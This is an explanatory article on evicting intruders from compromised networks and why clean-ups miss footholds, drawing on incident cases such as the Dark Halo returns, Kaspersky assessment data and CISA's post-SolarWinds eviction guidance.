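# Evicting intruders from compromised networks and the problem of missed footholds

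## What does it mean to evict an intruder from a network?

Evicting an intruder from a network means removing them along with every means they have of getting back in. This stage of handling a cyber incident comes after defenders have noticed the intrusion and limited its spread, and before they return the network to normal work. Companies, government agencies and the specialist firms they hire carry out evictions after espionage, data theft and ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment. Some guidance uses the word "eradication" for roughly the same stage.

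A foothold is anything that lets an intruder act in a network or get back into it, such as a hidden program, a stolen password or an extra account that nobody has noticed. Persistence refers to the techniques intruders use to keep footholds through reboots, password changes and clean-ups. Eviction is hard mainly because any foothold the defenders miss can let the intruder stay or return.

### One intrusion, from entry to recovery

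On July 11, 2024, intruders broke into a large US federal agency through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps and geographical data, on a server that anyone could reach from the internet. The flaw had become public on June 30, and it allowed a stranger to run commands on the server without logging in. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, later published an account of the case without naming the victim.

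From that first server, the intruders scanned the internal network for other machines. They tried passwords in bulk until some worked, a method called brute force, and took over service accounts, which programs use rather than people. They moved to a web server and then to a database server, a step called lateral movement. On July 24 they entered a second GeoServer through the same flaw, which the agency had not yet patched, although it was still within the federal deadline. On the web server they also installed a relay program, which passed traffic between the internal network and their own computer outside. They then opened a second connection, which CISA thinks was probably a backup.

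Detection took three weeks. The agency had endpoint detection and response software, which watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour. On July 15 it raised an alert about the relay program on the first GeoServer, but nobody acted on it. The web server had no such software. On July 31 the software flagged a suspicious file on the database server, and the security team isolated that machine. The next day the team examined the other affected systems remotely and contained the intrusion.

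Containment limits what an intruder can reach or do but does not remove the intruder, so the agency then asked CISA to search for persistence. The search started slowly. The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders, CISA could not at first get into the central log system, and a change-control board had to approve the installation of CISA's tools. CISA could not recover most of the files on the first GeoServer to confirm what was in them, and it never learned how the intruders had raised their privileges. It also found that someone had created new accounts and later deleted them, with no sign of further use. These gaps matter for eviction because an unrecovered script may have set up a foothold that nobody is looking for.

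The current US guidance on what should follow containment is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It describes eradication as the elimination of "persistence mechanisms and entry points", for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing every flaw that the intruder exploited. Under the guidance, responders should also look for persistence on machines beyond the known targets, because otherwise the incident may continue indefinitely elsewhere. During recovery, staff return systems to normal operation by restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines, installing patches and changing passwords, and they check the restored systems for signs of compromise before using them. The two stages overlap somewhat, because rebuilding a machine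 and changing a password both remove footholds, yet the guidance lists them under recovery.

Nelson and colleagues write that responders usually finished within a day or two in 2012, when the previous edition of the guidance appeared, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nevada's state government needed 28 days to recover from a ransomware attack in August 2025, according to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025).

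### Closing the hole, deleting the malware, removing the access

Suppose an intruder enters a small firm's network through a flaw in its web server, installs a remote-control program and copies the administrator's password. The firm discovers the break-in, patches the flaw and deletes the program. The following evening the intruder logs back in with the copied password, which looks much like a login by the administrator in the logs.

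Changing a password would have solved the firm's problem, but real intruders often steal something that few people think to change. In July 2026, CISA (2026) warned of attacks on organisations' own SharePoint servers, which run Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. The intruders were stealing the servers' machine keys. A machine key is a secret that a web server uses to sign data it sends to a visitor's browser, so that it can recognise the data as its own when the browser sends it back. Anyone with a copy of the key can forge data that the server will accept.

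In SC Media's *SharePoint vulnerability steals machine keys; fourth recent exploit*, Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, pointed out that an attacker who holds a machine key can regain access even after the server is patched and every other credential is changed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, a security-testing firm, added that most response plans concentrate on resetting passwords and disabling accounts, and that many organisations don't change machine keys as part of their standard process. Researchers at the security company watchTowr saw attackers extract the keys with a single request, a kind of intrusion that may leave no malware to delete.

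The repair therefore has several parts, each with a different purpose. For a similar wave of attacks a year earlier, CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) advised changing the keys, installing the update and then changing the keys again. That still left malicious modules, which are add-ons that an intruder has plugged into the web server. The Stack's *Sharepoint attacks* quotes CISA's warning that these load again when the server restarts unless someone has removed their entries from its configuration files by hand. CSA Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* put the patch first, to close the original hole, and the new keys second, to remove the main persistence mechanism. In 2026, CISA told organisations to hunt for traces of the intruder and deal with them before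 changing the keys, according to Help Net Security's *Another SharePoint RCE exploited* (2026).

These sequences differ in detail, but all of them put the key change after the step that shuts the intruder out of the server, presumably because an intruder who can still read the server's files can copy the new key as easily as the old one.

### Where footholds live

Footholds fall into four groups by location: on a machine, in identities, in cloud settings, or in network devices and firmware. The grouping is useful because a repair that clears one location often doesn't affect the others.

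Operating systems can start programs automatically, and intruders use these features. A scheduled task in Windows or a cron job on Linux runs a program at a set time. A service runs in the background, usually from the moment the machine starts. Start-up entries in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, list programs to launch when the machine starts or a user logs in. All of these survive a reboot, and some need one to start the program. Patches do not remove them, because they are normal features of the system, and changing a password does not stop a program that is already set to run.

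Some footholds are easy to spot. In one case the security company Huntress found a service named "Wsqhwr zajttrgb" that launched malware at start-up. Huntress' *Deep Dive* also describes a registry entry in the same attack that ran its commands through cmd.exe, the ordinary Windows command program, so the program was legitimate and only the instructions were suspicious. Other footholds are much harder to spot. Black Hills Information Security has presented a case in which an intruder hid for seven months in Windows' scheduled tasks, with no suspicious program names and no files known to be malicious.

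A foothold on a machine can also undo repairs. Sophos documents a script that intruders had stored inside a Windows management database. Every night at 11 pm it enabled the machine's Guest account, set a password for it and copied the Administrator's account information into it. If an employee had disabled the account during the day, the script would have enabled it again that night.

A web shell is another kind of foothold on the machine. It is a small script that an intruder places on a web server to carry out commands sent in ordinary-looking web requests. The intruders at the federal agency relied mainly on web shells, along with cron jobs and valid accounts. Patching the flaw used to install a web shell doesn't remove the shell, which continues to accept commands.

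An intruder can keep a foothold through an identity without leaving a program on any machine. A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Someone with a working credential can log in from elsewhere even after every infected computer has been wiped. The damage they can do depends on the account's privileges. An administrator of one machine can install software on it, read its files and create accounts. Most large organisations manage the accounts and permissions for their whole internal network in a Microsoft system called Active Directory, whose domain administrators control practically every machine that belongs to it. The intruders on the federal agency's database server ran a command that lists the domain administrators.

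An intruder who reaches that rank can create more accounts, quietly add rights to old ones and copy the stored passwords of everyone in the organisation in scrambled form. Resetting the one password the defenders know about then achieves very little. Active Directory also signs the tickets that prove users have logged in, so an intruder who steals the signing secret can forge tickets, much as with the SharePoint keys.

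Shared credentials also affect how far an eviction must extend. After intruders hid a backdoor in SolarWinds network-management software, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* applied to any network with machines that shared a trust relationship or account credentials with the affected software, so a computer that had never run the software could fall within the eviction's scope because of a shared password.

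After a login, many systems issue a token, a digital pass that spares the user from typing the password again. An intruder who copies the token gets in without the password, and changing the password does not always cancel existing tokens.

Intruders can also change settings in an organisation's cloud services. An organisation's space in a service such as Microsoft 365 is called its tenant, and an intruder with enough rights there can, for example, allow an outside application to read the organisation's mail. The permission is stored on the provider's computers, so it remains even if the organisation rebuilds every machine it owns. It is also separate from users' passwords, so resetting them may not revoke it.

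The last place an intruder can hide is the equipment itself. Routers and firewalls run their own software, which an organisation's security tools often cannot inspect. Computers also contain firmware, the built-in code that runs before the operating system loads, and an implant there survives a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Nelson and colleagues accept that when some of a highly sophisticated intruder's methods remain unknown, an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

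### One server, many changes

A case in Huntress' *Home Field Advantage* shows how quickly footholds accumulate. On June 26, the company detected malicious activity in a technology client's database software. The intruder had come in through a web page on the same machine. The page did not check what visitors typed, so they could send commands to the database, an old and familiar kind of mistake called an SQL injection flaw. The intruder then made a long series of changes to that one machine.

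| What the intruder changed | What the change was for | What a clean-up has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Turned on Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a machine from a distance | Logging in over the network | Turn it off again |
| Created an account named adminweb2$ and made it an administrator | Full control of the machine under a separate login | Delete the account and look for others |
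| Disabled Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program | Avoiding detection | Turn it on and scan again |
| Installed two BadIIS modules in the web server | Manipulating search-engine results, for instance by redirecting visitors | Remove the files and their configuration entries |
| Downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, and marked two related files in the Microsoft Edge updater's folder as hidden system files | Earning money with the victim's computer | Find and delete the files |
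| Registered the miner as a Windows service | Keeping the miner running | Delete the service |
| Added a tool called CnCrypt Protect | Probably further concealment | Remove the tool |
| Downloaded various scripts and batch files | Installing further payloads | Read them to learn what else they installed, then delete them |

Huntress considers the individual steps fairly ordinary but says its analysts do not often see so many on one machine. Several are independent of each other. Deleting the miner and its service, probably the most noticeable items, would leave behind an administrator account with remote access, and deleting the account would leave the web server's modules running. The list may be this long partly because the intruder did not try to disable the machine's other security tools. Without those tools, the analysts could have found fewer of the same changes.

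The clean-up also had to deal with the faulty web page, which is not in the table because it existed before the attack. Huntress warns that if the page had not been fixed, the intruder could have returned even after every trace was removed, and might then have acted in ways that took longer to detect. Wiping the machine would have cleared everything in the table at once, but putting the same page back would have let the intruder in again.

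## Why do clean-ups leave footholds behind?

Defenders have to find an intruder's footholds before they can remove them, and many evictions go wrong at this step. Responders call it scoping, and it involves working out which systems, accounts and credentials the intruder has touched. A foothold outside the scope stays in place however thoroughly the team cleans the rest. Teams miss footholds for several unrelated reasons, and a US think tank that had to expel the same spies three times ran into many of them.

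### Dark Halo's returns to the think tank

In late 2019 the security company Volexity began removing a group it called Dark Halo from the think tank's network. Satter (2020), in *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months*, reported that the job lasted until mid-2020 and that the group broke back in twice. Months later Volexity learned that Dark Halo had hidden a backdoor in SolarWinds' network-management software. The US and UK governments attributed the SolarWinds campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*. The Kremlin denies responsibility.

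Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) describes three incidents involving Dark Halo, a group that wanted the email of a few executives, policy experts and IT staff. In the first, Volexity found several tools, backdoors and other implants that had let the group stay undetected for several years. Yet Dark Halo relied mostly on programs already on the network, collecting mail about once a week, and used malware mainly for single tasks after losing another access route. A search for malware alone would miss most of what such a group does.

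After Volexity removed Dark Halo, the group returned by exploiting a flaw in the Exchange Control Panel, a web page for administering Microsoft's Exchange mail server. This was a new way in, but it may have depended on an old foothold. Volexity did not name the flaw, but the most likely candidate is one that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *APT Groups Attack Exchange Servers Via Patched Flaw*, Microsoft patched in February 2020 and attackers were exploiting about two weeks later. That flaw worked only for someone who already had a working login. In a post on it, Volexity (2020) explained that even an account without special privileges was enough, and that some attackers seemed to have been waiting for a chance to use stolen logins that had been useless to them until then. If Dark Halo used this flaw, it probably had a password that still worked after the first clean-up, or else it had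 obtained a new one.

Kim Zetter explains the return differently in her 2023 account for WIRED, in the passage that Longreads reprints. She writes that Volexity threw the group out, but it soon came back through a backdoor it had planted three years earlier and never used. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," Steven Adair, Volexity's founder, told her. That would make the return a case of a missed foothold. Both accounts could be true, since a group with a spare backdoor could also exploit a new flaw, but it is not clear that Zetter and Volexity are describing the same return.

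A dormant backdoor is hard to find because it leaves no trail of activity. Investigators can trace an active intruder from one login, command or network connection to the next. The backdoor is only a file or a setting, possibly on a machine that played no other part in the break-in, so the team has to look for it directly.

Towards the end of the Exchange incident, Volexity was surprised to see the group reading a user's mailbox, because the think tank used Duo, a service that asks for a second proof of identity after the password. The mail server had accepted a username and password without asking for the second proof, and Duo's logs contained no login attempt. Volexity ruled out a hijacked session and then examined a copy of the server's memory. The group had taken the secret key that linked the mail server to Duo. With the key, it could calculate the cookie value that the server expects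 from someone who has already passed the Duo check, so the password alone was enough.

This route into the mailbox was an old foothold. CISA describes the key as one that the group had previously stolen, and evidently nobody had replaced it, just as few organisations think to replace a SharePoint machine key. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, similarly overlooked several stolen credentials in 2023. The think tank had recently changed its passwords, Satter writes, which should have stopped the group before it could use the cookie. Volexity does not say how the group got the new password, but after the case it advised against replacing "Spring2020!" with "Summer2020!", which may hint that the new password resembled the old one.

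The group returned in July 2020 by a new route. Volexity noticed odd administrative commands in the mail system and traced the activity to the server that ran SolarWinds' Orion software, but it could not work out how the group had got there. Someone had rebooted the machines several times before Volexity arrived, which had erased a lot of evidence from memory. Adair suspected a bad update. In NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, he said that his team fixed the problem and checked that no one was still in the client's systems, "and we left it at that", because he thought he had too little evidence to approach SolarWinds. In December the security company FireEye published details of the backdoor in Orion's updates that matched what Volexity had seen.

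No search for old footholds could have prevented this return, because SolarWinds had delivered the backdoor in a routine update. Volexity doesn't say when the backdoor was installed, but SolarWinds had been shipping backdoored updates since the spring, so it may have arrived while Volexity was still dealing with the Exchange break-in. Once inside, the group created new footholds by scheduling tasks on other machines under names that looked like part of Windows. It also added its own devices to the list of those allowed to synchronise with several mailboxes, and a password reset would not have removed them.

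Some intruders return the same way they first got in. A group with links to China attacked an Azerbaijani oil and gas company in three waves between December 2025 and February 2026, repeatedly exploiting its Exchange server, according to The Hacker News' *Azerbaijani Energy Firm Hit by Repeated Microsoft Exchange Exploitation* (2026). In a case like that, the likely failure is that nobody properly closed the original hole.

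### Searches limited to the first alert

Most investigations start from an alert about one machine and follow the trail outwards. Kaspersky's *Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps* provides some evidence on what this leaves behind. It reports on the security company's 2025 compromise assessments, which are searches of a whole network for signs of intrusion, whether or not anything has raised an alert. Kaspersky's analysts scan the machines, go through security logs and network traffic, and compare what they find with intelligence on known attackers. If they find an incident, they may also start responding to it.

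General audits made up 56% of clients' requests for these searches, and 17% came from organisations that had just contained an incident and wanted to know whether anything remained. Kaspersky graded its findings by severity as follows.

| Reason for the assessment | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check after an incident | 40.7% | 25.9% | 33.4% |
| Report to an authority | 30.0% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
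| Acquisition of another company | 28.6% | 42.8% | 28.6% |
| General audit | 27.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |

Kaspersky takes the 40.7% as a sign that incident response, which usually deals only with the known incident, leaves other threats undetected. This is plausible, but the table is only weak evidence for it. Post-incident checks and general audits have almost the same share of low-severity findings, so they differ mainly in how many of the remaining findings Kaspersky graded high rather than medium. Organisations that have just suffered a break-in may also have weaker defences than those that order regular audits, in which case they would have more serious problems to find even if their responders had done their job well.

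The counts are probably small, too. Kaspersky's figures are percentages, but they fit about 27 findings from post-incident checks and 90 from general audits. If those are the real counts, chance alone would produce a gap this wide roughly one time in five.

The figures also come from one vendor's paying clients, and the vendor sells the service that its report recommends. About 71% of the incidents were in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. Most importantly, 40.7% is a share of findings, and it can't be converted into a share of failed evictions because a post-incident check that found nothing would not appear in the table. A post-incident finding also isn't necessarily a foothold of the same intruder.

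One of the cases is more persuasive than the table. A midsize company suffered a serious intrusion, and its response team contained and cleaned up everything within the scope of the original alert. The company then asked Kaspersky to look for anything else, and Kaspersky searched the whole network and found four more problems:

- On a Linux web server, a cron job kept downloading a web shell from a public code repository. If an employee had deleted the web shell, the job would have fetched another copy.
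- On a server that hosted a web application, a reverse shell was running. This is a connection that the compromised machine opens outwards to the attacker, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop it.
- On an employee's workstation, a data stealer called ClipBanker had added itself to the registry's start-up entries. It had also told Windows Defender to ignore its folder.
- In the Windows management database, an entry downloaded and ran a script. Its author had given the command that ran the script the alias "Kaspersky", presumably so that an administrator who glanced at it would take it for security software.

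All four were on machines outside the response team's original scope. The team's method could not have found them, because nothing led from the alert to those machines. Kaspersky calls the team's work on the incident it was handling rapid and effective, and there is no reason to doubt this. Kaspersky does not say that one intruder was behind all four, and a common data stealer on a workstation could easily have come from a different intruder.

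Alerts are a poor guide to the scope of an intrusion. Kaspersky attributes 60.7% of the missed incidents at least partly to the lack of any high-confidence alert, and 35.9% at least partly to nobody declaring an incident despite alerts. In 39% of engagements, Kaspersky also had to revise the response plan midway, for instance after analysts examined a piece of malware and found control servers they had not known about. It warns that teams that stick to an early plan may overlook footholds.

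A clean-up may even have to extend beyond the organisation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in September 2025 Volexity was investigating an intrusion by a Chinese-linked espionage group that had been inside a victim's network for at least 18 months. After the first clean-up, the group returned through an old foothold, stolen administrator credentials that still worked. It used them to connect to the victim's firewall, gave itself remote access through it and installed malware on a storage device. Volexity then discovered that, at about the time of the original break-in, the group had also infected a firewall at the outside firm that managed the victim's IT. Volexity believes the group came in through that firm, whose firewall even a perfect search of the victim's own network would have missed.

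### Unlisted machines and infected backups

An organisation can search only the machines it knows about. Kaspersky found machines missing from the organisation's inventory in 25% of its 2025 engagements, typically Linux web servers in the cloud. These servers often do not belong to Active Directory, so routine scans that rely on its list of machines miss them.

The backup system may still cover an unlisted server, and this can bring back a foothold that was deleted. An intruder puts a web shell on the server, and the next backup copies it. Somebody later deletes the web shell, perhaps without knowing what it was. Then the backup system restores the server's files, including the web shell.

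Of the web shells Kaspersky found in 2025, 60% were on active systems and 40% were in backups. A web shell in a backup gives intruders no access until someone restores it. But a team could clean every live server and still bring a foothold back during recovery, when the team is unlikely to expect one.

In one engagement, Kaspersky analysts found a web shell in a compressed archive on an internal file server, which could not have run it. The administrators said they had copied the folder from another server, which was offline at the time. When the analysts examined that server, they learned that the intruder had used it to run a script that set the same local administrator password on most of the organisation's Windows servers. The archived web shell was the first clue to this shared password. The company's security team had missed the infection of the original server because its inventory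 was poor.

### Two intruders in one network

Investigators naturally look for one story that explains all the evidence, but a case Microsoft described in June 2026 had two. Its incident-response team was responding to ransomware, which it traced to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2603. To keep its access, the group had created new administrator accounts, both on single machines and for the whole network, and set up several channels for remote access. It had also used a faulty driver, a piece of low-level software, to disable protections.

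The investigators found custom backdoors and evidence of DLL sideloading, in which an intruder gets a trusted program to load a malicious library. Storm-2603 was not known for either. Microsoft concluded that a second, unrelated group had been in the network at the same time and that each group's activity had masked the other's. OPSWAT, a security vendor that summarised the full report, notes that Microsoft did not confirm any coordination between the two groups. Forensic traces of the intruders' movement also led the investigators to another organisation hit by the same ransomware.

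When a network has two intruders, a clean-up may miss the second because the team can attribute everything odd to the first. A team that finds ransomware, and then the accounts and tunnels behind it, may think it has explained the whole incident and close it, leaving the second group's custom backdoors in place. If the team does find the second group's activity but credits it to the first, it may get the date of the break-in wrong and restore backups that it wrongly believes to be clean.

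There are other cases like Microsoft's. In 2014 the US government's personnel office expelled one set of intruders while another remained inside. Zetter calls Dark Halo the "second gang of thieves" at the think tank, so Volexity was already dealing with other intruders when it found them. How often this happens is unknown, because only the cases that somebody noticed come to light.

### Tools that administrators also use

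For remote access, Storm-2603 used Cloudflare's tunnelling service, the remote-support product Zoho Assist and connections through the code editor Visual Studio Code, so it did not depend on malware. It mapped the network with Velociraptor, a tool for investigating intrusions. Scans for malicious files are not designed to flag legitimate tools like these, and a responder who finds Velociraptor might assume that a colleague installed it.

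In every 2025 engagement that uncovered an incident, Kaspersky found both remote-management tools, such as TeamViewer, AnyDesk and PsExec, and living-off-the-land binaries, which are programs that come with the operating system and that intruders use for their own purposes. Because these programs turn up in every case, finding them has almost no diagnostic value. Analysts still have to learn who in the organisation normally uses each tool, from which machines and for what, which Kaspersky says takes a lot of work in each case. In 12% of cases, they also had trouble telling an intruder's traces from those left by authorised security testers.

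The judgement is harder still when an outside company does the administration. In May 2026 Microsoft published an advisory on an intrusion whose victim had hired a service provider to run a management tool. According to Expert Insights' *Trusted IT Tools Were All Attackers Needed to Spend Four Months*, the intruder's scripts ran through that tool and looked the same as routine administration. The intruder also installed a component on a domain controller, one of the servers that run Active Directory, to capture usernames and passwords when people signed in or changed their passwords. If defenders had reset everyone's passwords with that component still in place, the intruder would have captured the new ones.

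### Logs that no longer exist

Investigators need records of the intruder's activity to decide which machines and accounts are in scope, but organisations usually delete logs after a time to save money and space. If the intruder has been inside for longer than that, the records of their earliest activity are gone. MIT Technology Review (2021) made this point about the SolarWinds intrusions, which went unnoticed for longer than many organisations keep detailed logs.

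In Kaspersky's assessments, 30.8% of incidents had traces going back more than three months. The systems' logs were often gone by then, so the analysts had to reconstruct events from remaining evidence such as file dates. In the oldest case, they found cryptocurrency-mining malware on three domain controllers in May 2025, in files created in June and July 2021. The malware sat in a subfolder of the Windows fonts directory, where ordinary users see only font files. It had set up scheduled tasks and services to keep itself running, and it spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2017.

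Intruders also destroy records on purpose. Dark Halo wiped the logs of various services and deleted the evidence of its mailbox exports after each theft. Defenders can destroy evidence by accident, as happened with the reboots at the think tank.

Missing records indirectly cause missed footholds. If there is no log of which accounts logged in from a compromised server, the team can either treat every account that might have done so as stolen or leave some alone and risk the intruder still having access to one. The first choice is safer but may mean resetting thousands of passwords without evidence that they were stolen.

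### The odds of finding everything

Even a very good search is likely to miss something if there is enough to find. Suppose an intruder has left 20 footholds in a network and the defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and on average the defenders miss one. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

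Twenty is plausible, given that Huntress had to undo eight kinds of change on a single server. The 95% is only an assumption. Kaspersky's figures can't provide a real value, because nobody knows how many footholds its analysts missed.

The calculation also assumes that all the footholds are equally easy to find, which they are not. Suppose the defenders are certain to find 19 of the 20 but have no chance of finding the last, which is on a server missing from the inventory. The average chance is still 95%, but the chance of finding all 20 is zero. If the searches are independent and the average stays the same, unequal chances always make a complete sweep less likely, so 36% is the best case.

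The other assumption is that defenders find or miss each foothold independently of the rest. Without it, the chance of finding them all can be higher or lower. If an intruder always holds one foothold in reserve, a different one each time, and starts using it only after the defenders have finished, the defenders can find any given foothold 95% of the time and still never find them all. Adair's remark about the two doors describes something close to this.

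More often, probably, footholds share a reason for being missed. Suppose the team gets the scope right in four cases out of five. When the scope is right it finds each foothold with a probability of 99%, and when the scope is wrong with a probability of 79%. The average is again 95%, and the average number missed is again one. But the chance of finding all 20 is now about 66%:

0.8 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.66

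Misses cluster. A search is more likely to find every foothold than it would be if each miss were independent, but a search that misses any misses about 2.9 on average, compared with 1.6 if misses were independent. The midsize company in Kaspersky's report fits this pattern, with four problems missed because they were all on machines nobody had included.

Shared features can also help defenders. If an intruder uses the same file name or control server everywhere, finding one foothold can lead defenders to the rest. Careful groups avoid such repetition. According to The Hacker News, the Chinese-linked group that returned through the firewall gave its malware different names and means of persistence on each device. Kaspersky describes an attacker that builds a unique implant for every machine.

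The bunching matters when a team finds a missed foothold after declaring the job done. In the example, the scope is wrong in only 20% of all clean-ups but in about 58% of those that miss something. Deleting the leftover and closing the case again would then be a mistake more often than not, and the sensible response is to reconsider which machines and accounts the search should have covered.

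## What did the US government's eviction guidance after SolarWinds require?

In May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds backdoor became public, CISA published instructions for removing the intruders who had used it. Some federal agencies had to follow them by law. CISA dealt with missed footholds partly by relying less on searches. An agency that could not show that its credentials were safe had to treat them as stolen, and agencies that reached the eviction stage had to change every password in Active Directory, including those nobody had reason to suspect.

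### Who had to follow the instructions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the intrusion in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). It reported that the intruders were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. From February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds shipped in updates to its Orion software. Customers could download these updates from late March to early June. The code stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, then gathered information about the victim's network and contacted the intruders' computers. The intruders chose which victims to pursue.

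SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a backdoored update but that the intruders had compromised fewer than 100. A US National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. Having the backdoor was therefore weak evidence of a serious intrusion. Its absence didn't prove that a network was safe, because the same group had entered other networks by guessing passwords and using poorly protected administrator credentials, according to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*.

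On December 13, 2020, CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, which bound civilian federal agencies but not the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. It ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected Orion servers at once and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. After removing every foothold they knew of, agencies also had to treat all the machines that Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild them. Because agencies used Orion to monitor large networks, this could have meant rebuilding most of an agency's computers.

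By January 2021, CISA had replaced that order with rules that depended on how far the intruders had got. Category 1 networks had never run a backdoored version. In Category 2 networks, investigators had shown that the backdoor had at most made first contact with the intruders, with no follow-on activity. Category 3 networks had evidence of follow-on activity, such as the backdoor contacting a second control server. An agency that could neither examine its machines nor search for traces had to assume a breach and find a contractor who could investigate. Agencies in Categories 2 and 3 had to isolate their backups of the affected software so that nobody restored the backdoor by accident.

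The eviction guidance applied to Category 3 agencies. All of them had to complete the preparatory phase, but only those that found further signs of the intruders had to carry out the eviction. In a supplement dated April 22, 2021, CISA set a deadline of noon on July 16, or 90 days after any later discovery of follow-on activity. Agencies had to document and justify every departure from the instructions and give CISA a dated plan for anything unfinished, and each department's chief information officer had to vouch for the result.

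CISA planned to give the instructions directly to the affected agencies and released them to the public on May 14. The intruders could read them from then on, while some agencies were presumably still carrying them out.

### Before the eviction

Agencies first had to define the boundary of the network they were cleaning. CISA told them to list the systems that verify users' identities, such as Active Directory or Duo, and then every system that relies on those to accept logins, regardless of its physical location or its position on the network diagram.

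Next, staff had to list every credential that the Orion server stored or used and investigate the accounts for suspicious activity. CISA suggested a "transitive mapping" of credentials to the systems they had been used to access. Suppose the Orion server held the password of a service account that logs in to a backup server, and the backup server's memory still holds the credential of a database administrator who logged in earlier. If her account can open the payroll database, that database is in scope, although the Orion server never connected to it. The team repeats the exercise with each new machine until the list stops growing. In a network where administrators share accounts, the list may grow to include the domain administrators, and therefore practically every system.

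The mapping depends on login records, which an agency may no longer have. CISA therefore required any agency that could not confirm that all the activity of its credentials was harmless to proceed as if the intruders had taken the most powerful administrator credentials on the Orion server. It noted that in many cases the intruders might have had such access for months. Treating credentials as unsafe unless shown otherwise takes more work, but it makes the result depend less on old logs.

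CISA also warned that if an agency found stolen administrator credentials or forged logins to cloud services, fixing individual accounts and servers would probably not remove the intruders. It said the agency should consider everything inside the boundary compromised and rebuild the systems that manage identity. In many cases, the safest course would be to rebuild the entire environment.

The rest of the preparation was more conventional. Staff had to search for known traces of this group and check the settings of the network devices that Orion managed, both those in use and those that would load at the next restart, since an intruder can change one without the other. They then had to reduce the routes in and out by deleting firewall rules that nobody could justify and limiting connections between workstations. They also had to keep domain controllers off the web, because Microsoft had found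 that administrators often browsed from them. For the cloud, they had to record how internal accounts linked to Microsoft's services and look for changes to application permissions.

CISA put this investigation before the main eviction, although the December directive had already required agencies to remove the footholds they knew of. Not all responders favour investigating first.

Throughout, staff had to discuss the eviction only on systems that the intruders had not compromised. The group specialised in reading email, so it could have read a plan sent that way before the network team did. CISA itself lacked adequate backup communication systems, staff and secure space during the SolarWinds response, according to its parent department's auditor, the DHS Office of Inspector General.

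### Eleven steps in a fixed order

CISA required agencies to complete the steps of the eviction phase fully and in the order given. The guidance explains few of the steps, so the purposes in the last column are mostly inferences from what each step does.

| Step | What staff had to do | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut the network off from the internet | Stop the intruders from controlling anything inside |
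| 2 | Reset the password of the krbtgt account, twice | Cancel forged login tickets |
| 3 | Delete known malware, backdoors and implants | Remove the footholds that the search had found |
| 4 | Check the software on network devices, reload it if possible and restart them | Remove changes to routers and firewalls |
| 5 | Unenrol suspicious devices and apps that supply a second proof of identity | Stop the intruders from passing that check |
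| 6 | Rebuild machines that the intruders had altered | Remove footholds that the search had missed on them |
| 7 | Restrict administrator accounts and give them dedicated workstations | Make new administrator passwords harder to steal |
| 8 | Change passwords, keys and other secrets | Make stolen credentials useless |
| 9 | Separate Microsoft's cloud services from the internal network and clean them | Remove footholds in cloud settings |
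| 10 | Clear stored internet address lookups and restart all servers and workstations | Clear out old data and bring every machine up to date |
| 11 | Verify that staff had finished every step | Catch the machines and accounts that they had skipped |

Changing passwords and keys was probably the largest job. It covered administrators, service accounts, ordinary users, the separate administrator account on each Windows machine, and the keys that network devices use to recognise one another. CISA also warned that Windows keeps a scrambled password for accounts that log in with a smart card, and an intruder who copies it can log in without the card. After the changes, staff had to watch for failed logins, which could come from either an intruder trying an old password or a program that nobody had updated.

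One item on the list required agencies to replace the secrets used in two-factor authentication for remote access. These would include a key like the one Dark Halo stole from the think tank's mail server, the kind of foothold that defeated the second clean-up.

The plan required agencies to replace credentials whether or not there was evidence of theft, but to delete only the malware they knew about. CISA also allowed them to consider leaving a machine alone if the intruders had read its data without visibly altering it. A password stolen without the agency's knowledge would therefore stop working, but a dormant backdoor on a machine nobody suspected could survive all eleven steps unless the agency chose a full rebuild.

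### Forged tickets and the double reset

Resetting the krbtgt password deals with a way of getting in that no search of the machines would reveal. Kerberos is the login system inside Active Directory. When an employee logs in, a domain controller gives her computer a ticket, which the computer later exchanges for access to files, printers and other services without asking for her password again. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key that it derives from the password of krbtgt, a special account that no person uses.

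Domain controllers do not keep a list of the tickets they have issued, so they accept any ticket that decrypts properly with the krbtgt key. An intruder who has copied the key can therefore forge a ticket outside the network that names any user, grants domain administrator rights and remains valid for years. Security specialists call this a golden ticket. Changing the named user's password does not cancel it, because the ticket does not depend on that password.

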